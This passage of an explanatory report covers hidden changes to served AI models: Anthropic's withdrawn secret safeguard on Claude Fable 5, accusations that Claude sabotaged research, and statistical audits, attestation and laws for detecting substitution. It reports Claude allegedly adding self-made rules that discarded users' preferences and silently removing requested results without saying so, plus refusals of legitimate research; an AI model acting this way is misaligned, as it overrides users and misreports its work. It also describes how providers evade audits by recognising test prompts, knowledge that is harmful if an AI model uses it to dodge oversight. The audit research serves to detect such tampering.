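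*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic explained the secrecy. If a visible safeguard shows a notice, someone can reword the request until the notice disappears, and will then know that the full model is answering. To stop this, the provider needs a broader classifier that catches the reworded versions, but that classifier will also catch more innocent requests. Without a notice, an attacker can't tell as easily which wording worked. Anthropic said that it could therefore target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

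This argument is plausible even though the card disclosed the policy, because rivals would have known that the safeguard existed but not which requests triggered it. They could have probed the safeguard with problems whose answers they already knew, but that would have taken more work than looking for a notice.

Its weakness is that only Anthropic could check how many false positives there were. When a visible safeguard blocks an innocent request, the user can complain, which helps the company correct the classifier. Users don't know when a hidden safeguard has affected their request, so they have no reason to complain.

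A false positive also does more damage when the user can't see it. An engineer who asks for code to test a new training method can switch to another company's model if a notice appears. Without a notice, mediocre code may make the method perform badly, and the engineer may abandon a good idea. A hidden safeguard can therefore do more harm than a visible one even if it affects fewer people, depending on how often they would rely on a weakened answer without checking it.

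### The objections and the reversal

Lambert objected mainly to the deception. He thought Anthropic had the right to filter biology and cybersecurity requests openly, even with filters that seemed too sensitive. He asked why requests about AI research could not have the same visible downgrade, and the difference made him suspect Anthropic was protecting its market position. He also argued that research outside the leading companies helps make AI safe, and said he could not trust the best available model in his own field.

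Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI policy, called the announcement "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI. Goldman quotes him arguing that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the claim that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Others objected to the limits themselves. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so frontier AI would keep advancing but power would become less equal. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the policy would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic responds in the revised card that its classifiers target a narrow area and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Outsiders could start to test that claim only once the safeguard was visible.

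On 10 June, one day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers, as one would expect from its argument about narrow and broad safeguards.

Under the new policy, a flagged request in Anthropic's apps goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to let another model take over. The change addressed Lambert's question about a visible downgrade, and on 11 June he praised how quickly it came but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Howard's and Neyshabur's objections remained, because Fable 5 still would not do the work. Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop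 this category of refusals.

Anthropic revised the card on 11 June but kept a short account of the original safeguard in section 7.6, which concerns the model's possible welfare. The safeguard had modified Claude's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" in the model. The released version of the safeguard did not increase the signs of distress. If it also avoided the reasoning failures, which users might have noticed, it would have been harder to detect than the prototypes.

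### What the visible fallback did to benchmarks

Even the visible fallback could be hard to notice. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Independent organisations testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task.

Fallbacks were far more common in these tests than in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis, which tested the model before its release, found them on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took over partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The second group may have been harder, but Opus 4.8 also did worse than Fable 5 on the test as a whole, passing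 15.8% of tasks.

Fable 5's benchmark scores could depend heavily on how testers counted refusals. When Vals AI tested it on graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with Opus 4.8 answering the questions it refused. It scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when each refusal counted as a failure. Anthropic's figures show a smaller effect on Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, where 20.9% of trials fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on those tasks, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5.

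The biology and cybersecurity classifiers probably caused most of these fallbacks, so the figures are weak evidence about the limits on AI development. Because the fallbacks were visible, Vals AI knew which questions the model had refused and could publish two scores. With the original hidden safeguard, testers would have had one score and no way to separate the weakened answers from the others. That score would probably have been almost as high as without the safeguard, because few general benchmarks contain much frontier AI development. A score that high would have reassured customers who were getting weaker answers.

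### The accusations of November 2026

Anthropic limited a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, in a different way and disclosed the limits. In the launch announcement, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), Anthropic said that during training it had held back some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, to about the level of the older Opus 5.5. It said that it did not alter these skills while serving the model, and that users would see a fallback to another model for a few topics.

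On 24 November, Pietro Schirano, a startup founder and former Anthropic contractor, accused Claude of trying to "sabotage the work at every stage" when people used it for AI research. MadRobot reports that the post had nearly three million views. A developer who posts as Astropulse then compared two image models trained on his own work, one built with Claude and one with Google's Gemini Neon. He presented the Neon version as better after 4,000 training steps than the Claude version after 24,000. He also said that an audit by Neon had found damage in every project Claude had worked on, and that removing Claude's changes made one system run 1.6 times faster.

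The most detailed accusation came from Jake Kozloski, head of the dating company Keeper. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kozloski also used Neon for an audit, which found that Claude had added rules that treated skin tone as a protected subject. In a test Kozloski shared, a member had marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, and the code discarded the whole entry, including the eye colour. Keeper estimated that this had happened to about 6.5% of members who had written preferences about looks. Kozloski also accused Claude of sabotaging a model that estimated members' IQ, but was still gathering evidence for that claim.

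Anthropic denied any sabotage. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Arbus as saying the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time" and has not trained Claude to sabotage work. Arbus thought some of the reports showed "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. That would fit Kozloski's account, in which Claude seemed to agree to an instruction but later removed the result without reporting it.

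Kozloski's evidence that the code discarded preferences is fairly strong because anyone with the code can rerun the test, but it doesn't show that Anthropic caused the fault. If Arbus is right, the provider had changed nothing, so this was neither a covert alteration nor a silent update. Keeper would still have had a product that ignored instructions without Keeper knowing.

The other evidence is weaker. The difference between one pair of image models could reflect sabotage or an ordinary difference in skill between Claude and Neon. An audit that finds damage in every project needs a comparison, since an auditor looking for sabotage may see it in any code. A fairer test would give Neon unlabelled code by Claude, other models and people, and count how often it reported sabotage in each group. Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026) reports that when Xinya Du corrected an experiment on the alleged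 sabotage, the gap shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant.

Breunig had seen no complete records or repeatable experiments from the accusers by 27 November. He had found Claude silently changing several variables between experiments, but GPT and GLM models did the same, and instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem. He also dismissed Claude's admissions of fault, which Schirano had mentioned, because a model will usually apologise to an angry user even for good work. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial, but no published evidence shows that Anthropic deliberately weakened Claude's answers in November.

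Breunig thinks the June policy is a large part of why AI researchers were so ready to suspect Anthropic. That is likely, although users had also accused the company of degrading its models in 2024 and in spring 2026. Like the students who had heard that Marchant and colleagues' laboratory was unreliable, Claude's users now had a reason to blame the provider for any bad result.

The new accusation also drew on the old policy. In *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research*, Faisal (2026) describes a widely shared post that quoted a system card as evidence that Anthropic was secretly weakening answers about language model research. Faisal calls the excerpt unverified. Arbus said that screenshots of an outdated Fable 5 card were circulating. The June wording was genuine, but Anthropic had withdrawn it more than five months earlier.

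## Statistical audits of which model is being served

A statistical audit can settle some disputes of the kind that arose over Claude in November 2026. The auditor collects many outputs, compares them with a reference, and applies a fixed rule to decide whether the served model has changed.

Software can find changes that people miss because it can add up differences too small to see in any one answer. Suppose a single answer gives a d′ of 0.25. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an auditor with one answer would catch the change about 8% of the time. Averaging 100 independent answers multiplies d′ by the square root of 100, to 2.5, and raises the detection rate to about 80%. This probability of detecting a change of a given size is called the test's power.

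### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had got worse. OpenAI vice-president Peter Welinder denied it on 13 July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI*. That month, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove the users right. It tested the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 on whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

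All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 numbers that were not prime. GPT-4's March snapshot almost always answered that a number was prime, and its June snapshot almost always answered that it was not. Neither was really checking for divisors. The original test measured how often the model recognized primes, but not how often it mistook other numbers for primes, so a change in its usual guess looked like a collapse in its ability.

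In a revised version of the paper, half of the 1,000 numbers were not prime, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The critics had left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of the non-primes in the paper's range are even and so easy to recognise. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The March snapshot could apparently handle the easy cases when it reasoned step by step. The June snapshot did not follow the instruction to reason, and its replies averaged four characters, down from 638 in March. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, the gap was much smaller, with accuracy at 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June.

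GPT-4's behaviour had therefore changed a great deal, but there was little evidence that it had lost an ability. The change could still have broken programs that depended on the old behaviour. The paper did not show that OpenAI had changed anything secretly, since the company offered both snapshots under separate names. The comparison was possible only because the March snapshot was still available.

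### One test, step by step

A score on one kind of question can change for many reasons, so later audits compare whole sets of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of data come from the same source. Their test works like this:

1. The auditor fixes the prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
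2. The auditor sends each prompt about ten times, because a model can give a different reply each time. This produces 250 replies.
3. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model with the same settings and collects another 250 replies as a reference.
4. A program measures the distance between the two sets. It compares pairs of replies to the same prompt, position by position, and records how much they match.
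5. The auditor sets a threshold by repeatedly drawing two sets of replies from the trusted copy and measuring the distance between them. Any distance here is due to chance.
6. If the distance for the audited service exceeds the threshold, the auditor concludes that it is not serving the same thing as the trusted copy.

The distance in step 4 is

A + B − 2C

where A is the average match between two reference replies, B is the average match between two replies from the service, and C is the average match between a reply from each. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose that A is 0.30, B is 0.34 and C is 0.27. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.54 = 0.10. If 95% of the distances in step 5 were below 0.04, a threshold of 0.04 would give a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the auditor would flag this service.

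At that false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with another, the test detected every swap except some between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

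"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11 of them, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test could not show whether the cause was compression, a bug or something else. Together AI passed every test, although it disclosed that it compressed models. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI, and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

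### Telling a cheaper model from honest variation

A provider that recognises an audit can answer it with the genuine model, and an audit that sends the same Wikipedia fragment ten times is easy to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending 100 ordinary user prompts once each. For every prompt, the auditor also generates 100 replies from their own copy of the model, scores all the replies by how unusual their words are for that model, and finds where the service's reply ranks. If the service is running the genuine model, its replies are equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so if too many land near one end, the model is probably different.

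Zhu and colleagues averaged the power of their test over every substitution rate from 0% to 100%. A useless test with a 5% false-alarm rate would score about 0.05. Their test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against models compressed to 4 bits, but only 0.05 against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, so it could not detect those. It scored at least 0.86 when the provider had added a hidden instruction for the model to ignore its safety rules. Such an instruction changes the tone of nearly every reply. An instruction to favour one sponsor's books would probably be much harder to detect with general prompts.

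The differences these methods detect can be trivial. Gao and colleagues' method flagged one company's Mistral service every time, mainly because a space was missing at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the method flagged the service only 21% of the time.

Honest companies also differ in how randomly their models choose words, how strongly they discourage repetition, and which default instructions they add. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that tolerates these differences. The test runs the claimed model on each reply from the service and calculates how improbable the text is under that model, compared with text the model would write itself. It then adjusts for the randomness setting that best fits the whole batch. An honest company's settings tend to shift all the replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual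 replies that remain improbable after the adjustment.

The program counts a reply as surprising if it scores more than three standard deviations above the value expected from the claimed model. To decide how many surprising replies should flag a service, Mei and colleagues simulated honest services with 16 to 19 different configurations and used the most lenient result. In an audit of 200 requests, the threshold was more than five to eight surprising replies, depending on the model and the length of the replies. If the provider substitutes another model for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, but not all of them will be surprising.

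For its main substitutes at that 10% rate, API-TAIL had a power of 0.33 on short replies from the Qwen model and 0.69 on ordinary-length ones. For Gemma, its power was 0.89 and 1.00. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. When Mei and colleagues set the thresholds of the two older methods to tolerate the same honest configurations, neither detected any of the 10% substitutions. They had to adapt those methods and had an interest in the outcome, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a test will be as powerful in a real market as in the laboratory.

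The results also depended heavily on which model was substituted. This table gives API-TAIL's power for ordinary-length replies when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and the auditor sent 200 requests.

| Substitute | 5% of requests replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
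| Qwen3.6-27B, served by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show versions of the same model. The developer's version was almost undetectable, and doubling the number of requests did not make it easier to detect. How a company serves the substitute can therefore matter as much as which substitute it chooses.

### Auditing resellers of Claude and GPT

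These tests need a copy of the model's weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish for Claude or their main GPT models. An auditor can still compare a reseller with the official service. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) do this in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* by asking models for random digits and coin flips. Language models are bad at producing random results, and each is biased in its own way. With 80 requests, their method, IRIS, detected a 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models they tried. They excluded the other 54 because the replies were too similar, often because the models were closely related.

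In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of answers from 20 relays, which are services that pass users' requests on to a model company, often at a discount. For both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, they chose 25 questions that the official model usually answered correctly and at least two cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official service.

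Seven of the ten cheap relays gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten relays that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, chance could produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. The largest difference was at a relay whose "Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official model.

Wu and colleagues then measured how well their test detects substitution by mixing saved answers from official and cheaper models. When either of two cheap substitutes supplied 10% of the answers, they flagged the Opus mixtures about 94% of the time and the Astra mixtures about half the time. But when the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, they never flagged the 10% mixture and flagged the 25% mixture only 4% of the time. These detection rates are probably optimistic because the researchers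 had chosen the questions using the same substitute answers. They got no false alarms when they compared official answers with each other, but they compared only one pair of collections.

Even a large gap in accuracy does not prove that a relay swapped the model. In an early trial, removing an instruction about refusals coincided with a rise in Opus's score from 6 to 20 out of 40. Results also changed over time, with seven of 35 combinations of relay and model gaining or losing a flag when Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. One relay that had matched the official Astra now scored 25 percentage points lower, and some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. A relay that sent some requests to an older model would produce answers like these.

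### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

A relay can save money by using the genuine model for the start of a conversation and a cheaper one for the rest. Each request normally includes the whole conversation so far, so later messages cost more. Tian (2026) calculated in *Contagious Fingerprints* that switching after the fourth of eight turns would cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

A substitute model is harder to detect when it takes over partway through a conversation, because models imitate the style of the conversation they are continuing. Tian trained a program to recognise models from their writing. When Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a whole conversation, the program could tell 87% of the time that the reply was not from Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Haiku took over a conversation that Sonnet had begun, the rate fell to 54%. With DeepSeek as the substitute, it fell from 97% to 72%. Training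 the program on conversations with a switch raised the rate for Haiku only to 62%.

Asking for random numbers still exposed the substitutes, but it also produced false alarms. When asked for a random digit, Gemma gave 3 in 94% of cases in new conversations, but 7 in 77% of cases late in long conversations. An auditor whose reference came from new conversations would have flagged the genuine Gemma as a substitute every time and the genuine Sonnet 28% of the time.

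Tian solves this by giving the reference the same history. At each turn, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model several times and ranks the relay's reply among the official ones. With four official replies, a relay reply that also comes from the official model will rank last one time in five, so a single turn is weak evidence. After four turns, the audit detected 81% of the conversations with a substitute, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

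### Rare and targeted changes

All of these tests looked for changes to at least 5% of replies. A change can be much rarer, like Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Let ε be the share of the auditor's requests that the provider alters, q the chance that an altered answer stands out as unusual, and m the number of requests. According to Zhang and colleagues, the chance of seeing at least one altered answer that stands out is

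1 − (1 − εq)^m

If q is 1, this is the chance that the sample includes at least one altered answer. With ε at 0.0003 and 200 requests, that chance is 1 − 0.9997²⁰⁰, or about 6%. In the other 94% of audits, every answer would be genuine, so no analysis could find anything wrong. The auditor would need about 10,000 requests to be 95% sure of including an altered answer.

An auditor can sample an altered answer without noticing the change. If only one in ten altered answers stands out, the auditor needs ten times as many requests as if all of them did.

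| Share of the auditor's requests altered | Requests needed if every altered answer stands out | Requests needed if one in ten stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 59 |
| 10% | 29 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 0.03% | About 10,000 | About 100,000 |

Even these numbers hold only if genuine answers never look unusual. If 1% of them do, about 100 genuine answers would stand out among 10,000 requests, and that number would typically vary by about ten from one audit to the next. The three altered answers would be too few to distinguish from this variation. To detect the change with 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor would need about 1.2 million requests, even if every altered answer stood out. When genuine answers can also stand out, halving the share of altered answers roughly quadruples the number of requests needed.

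The calculation also assumes that the provider alters requests at random, or that the auditor's prompts resemble ordinary traffic. If the provider alters only requests about training frontier language models, asking the model to generate a million random digits or continue Wikipedia articles will never trigger the change. Audits can find some narrow changes with unrelated prompts, because extra training can affect a model's behaviour everywhere. Gao and colleagues retrained a Llama model on programming tasks and could detect the difference in its Wikipedia text. But if a separate program decides which requests to weaken, the unchanged model answers all other requests.

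An auditor who suspects a particular topic should therefore ask about that topic. If half of the chosen prompts trigger the change, five requests give a 97% chance of getting at least one altered answer. If one in five altered answers is noticeable, 29 requests give a 95% chance of getting a noticeable one. An auditor who guesses the topic correctly needs hundreds of times fewer requests.

An auditor who doesn't know which topic a hidden change affects may have to test many. With 50 topics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The auditor can lower that chance by using a stricter threshold for every topic, but each test will then need more requests to keep the same power.

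A weakened answer may contain no error, so the best prompts are tasks with measurable results, such as writing code that trains a small model. The auditor can compare how well the code works over many attempts. If the provider applies the change only to certain customers, the auditor has to send the requests from an affected account.

A provider may also recognise the test. Tian found that a simple program could identify 98% of common audit questions while mistaking 1% of real user requests for them. A relay could use such a program to send audit questions to the genuine model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, cautions that passing Gao and colleagues' test does not certify a service, since the test covers only the answers examined.

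### Trusted references and trusted hardware

An audit needs a reliable reference for what the model should produce. Anyone with enough computing power can get one for an open model by running it themselves. Auditors can compare a reseller of a closed model with the official service, if the provider's terms allow such testing. But nobody outside the company has an independent copy of the model to check the official service against. A customer who has saved old answers can detect a later change, but can't show that the old answers were unaltered.

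An official service's results can also vary without any deliberate change. In Wu and colleagues' study, the official Astra's accuracy on the chosen questions ranged from 95.2% to 99.2% across collections. An auditor who treated the accuracy from one collection as exact might flag an honest reseller whose accuracy differed by a few points.

Hardware attestation could reduce the need for samples. Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. When software starts there, the processor calculates a short code, called a hash, from the software and its data, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The user's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. If the provider has changed the program or the weights inside the protected area, the hashes won't match.

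Checking a hash of the software would suit rare changes well, because code that weakens 0.03% of answers is always part of the software and affects the hash even when it isn't altering anything. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier paper on model substitution recommended trusted hardware for low substitution rates because they are so hard to detect with statistical tests.

However, attestation proves only that a particular program is running. If the hash covers the weights but not the hidden instructions, the router or the code for a steering vector, the provider can change any of those without failing the check. Even if the hash covers everything, users still need to know what the approved program does, because a hidden safeguard in the approved version would pass every check. Someone the users trust would have to inspect the program and publish its hash.

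A relay could also change an answer after it leaves the protected hardware. The model company can prevent this by signing each answer, but Wu and colleagues point out that a signature on the answer doesn't verify the number of tokens on the bill. Five of the relays they tested reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Signing and attestation both need the provider's cooperation, and the relays offered neither through their ordinary interfaces.

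### Whether AI models notice altered text

For users without a reference, asking a model to identify itself does not work. In Tian's tests, DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and a hidden instruction made every substitute model claim to be the one the customer had paid for.

Models are also poor at detecting changes to their own writing. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models on simple factual questions. The software replaced each "the" that a model wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", which any human reader would notice was wrong, and the model had to continue from the altered text.

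Between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, depending on the model. Fewer than one reply in 1,000 said that a word had been substituted. Much more often, the reply became incoherent or fixated on the strange word. Models that mentioned it usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Similarly, some people in the choice blindness experiments assumed they had pressed the wrong key.

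The experiment measured only whether models noticed changes without being asked to look for them. A model told to check a finished text might do much better, as models did when researchers asked them to find planted spreadsheet errors. Cetoli also did not test models as large as those leading companies now offer, or measure how often models complain about unaltered text. False alarms matter because, as Cetoli notes, models tend to say yes when asked whether they have detected a change. An AI auditor therefore needs testing on unaltered work before anyone relies on its reports of tampering.

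The models' probabilities were more informative than their comments. All 19 models assigned lower probabilities, on average, to the text that followed a substitution than to their normal writing, even when the reply never mentioned the odd word. API-TAIL relies on the same kind of measurement rather than asking the model whether anything has changed. This works for open models, but users of a closed model usually can't get the full probabilities, and any they do get come from the provider they are trying to check.

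## What providers publish and what the law requires them to tell users

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has an independent copy of their main models to test against, so what users can learn about a change depends largely on what the company publishes. Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies publish in their Silent Updates Scorecard, which covers nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and seven hosting services, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Together AI.

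### What nine providers disclose

The scorecard rates providers on 29 questions, such as whether a customer can choose a version that won't silently change, whether release notes describe changes in behaviour, and how much notice customers get before a model is retired. One researcher answered the questions from public documents and ordinary developer access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. When all nine providers scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

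The providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Cohere and AI21 could earn at most 35 points because they have no comparable chatbot. Scoring them out of 35 raises the average to 45.0% and puts Cohere slightly ahead of OpenAI.

Many of the points have little to do with hidden changes, so the answers to particular questions are more useful than the average.

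| What the provider makes public | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Which of those changes affect safety | 2 of 9 |
| Which snapshot a general product name points to | 2 of 9 |
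| The exact snapshot used in the safety tests | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to match the served model to its safety tests | None |

Most providers don't document changes in their models' behaviour. The paper counts four that do in its text, but three in the score beside it. Providers record new models and prices much more thoroughly, so a developer can easily learn that a new model exists but may not learn that the current one has begun to refuse more requests.

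Chatbot users get even less information than developers. Seven of the providers run both a chatbot and a service for developers, and none of the seven discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses. A label such as "GPT-5" did not count as disclosure, because several snapshots share it.

Six of the seven hosting services met three of the four criteria set for hosts. Their main weakness was disclosing numerical precision, which only Together AI publishes for each model. Hosts and developers also retire the same model at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it until 10 September.

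### Safety tests that outsiders can't match to a model

A customer can't confirm that the model answering today is the one that passed the published safety tests. Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI's system card lists safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but developers request dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which snapshot the scores are for.

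Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, which developers can request by a fixed name. However, some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. The company also supplies the model name returned with an answer, so customers can't use it to check that the weights, hidden instructions and classifiers match the ones Anthropic tested.

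*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reached the same conclusion after reviewing the public documents of seven developers and six hosts. To pass, a provider had to name the version it tested, show users which version was answering, and explain when a change in behaviour would lead to new tests or limit earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers did all three. The two studies' samples probably overlap, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

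Hosts can technically give evaluators a better link to the version they tested. Replicate, one of the hosts on the scorecard, identifies every version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can later request exactly the same version. But unless trusted hardware signs the hash, the evaluator still relies on Replicate to run that version.

These findings show missing public information, not misconduct, since a provider could keep excellent internal records and still score zero. A provider could also score well without telling users that their answers were altered, as Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5 showed.

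### Contracts that discourage testing

Users and researchers could make up for poor disclosure by testing the models themselves, but six of the nine providers have terms that may forbid it. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking (measuring a model's performance on a fixed set of tasks). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 have neither restriction.

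Broader rules against building competing products are a weaker obstacle than an outright ban on testing, since an academic testing for hidden changes isn't obviously building a competing product. But companies do enforce these rules. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its rule on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The host Together AI forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking", although it discloses more about precision than the other hosts do.

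Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose, and notify the provider within a fixed period. The notice should come after the test, because a dishonest provider that was notified beforehand could recognise the tester's account and answer with the genuine model.

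### What four sets of rules require

*Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers consumer contracts for digital services, and the EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices across the United States.

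| Rules | Who must be told | Trigger | Does a change to routing or hidden instructions count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, Article 19 | The consumer | A change to a continuing service that goes beyond upkeep | Probably |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mainly regulators and companies that build on the model | "Material" or "substantial" changes, without a clear definition | Often unclear |
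| California's SB 53 | The public, through the developer's website | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably not, if the model itself stays the same |
| US ban on deceptive practices | Consumers | A misleading claim or omission that affects their decisions | Yes, if it misleads them |

Article 19 of the EU directive comes closest to requiring companies to tell individual users about changes. If a company changes a continuing service more than is necessary to keep it up to standard, the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the change must not cost the consumer extra, and the company must inform the consumer clearly. The article covers the whole service, so a new router or hidden instruction could count as a change, just as new weights could.

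If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice on a "durable medium", such as an email. The notice must describe the change and its timing, and the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days. The consumer cannot cancel on these grounds if the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the required standard.

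A dispute over OpenAI's safety router of September 2025 would depend heavily on the meaning of "minor". A subscriber could argue that they had paid to choose their model and that a blog post promising the change "soon" was not proper notice. OpenAI could reply that the change did no harm because the model the router chose handled sensitive messages better. The directive alone does not settle such a dispute.

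The article protects only consumers, and it applies only to changes, so it doesn't cover limits that were there from the start. Claude Fable 5 had its hidden safeguard at launch, so a customer who first subscribed to use it would have had trouble pointing to a modification. An existing subscriber might have had a better case. Someone also has to discover a hidden change before anyone can complain that the notice was missing.

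The AI Act requires documentation, transparency and monitoring after release, and its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out how companies can comply. The documentation is mainly for regulators and companies that build products on a model, not for users. Abraham and Bucknall criticise these rules for referring to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them. The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold for a substantial modification, but it is set in computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. A hidden instruction involves no training, so it would not reach such a threshold however much it changed the answers.

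The California Legislature's *SB 53, Wiener. Artificial intelligence models* has a similar limitation. It followed a broader bill that the governor had vetoed, and a California State Assembly committee called its approach "very light-touch". According to a California Legislature analysis, developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that these reports summarise assessments of the model's risks and that developers may redact trade secrets.

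A report on a website is useful to researchers, and public documentation exposed the safeguard on Fable 5. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to notify the person whose answer has changed. A company that reroutes requests between two existing models could also argue that it hasn't modified either. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, according to the think tank AEI's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

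### Hidden steering as deception

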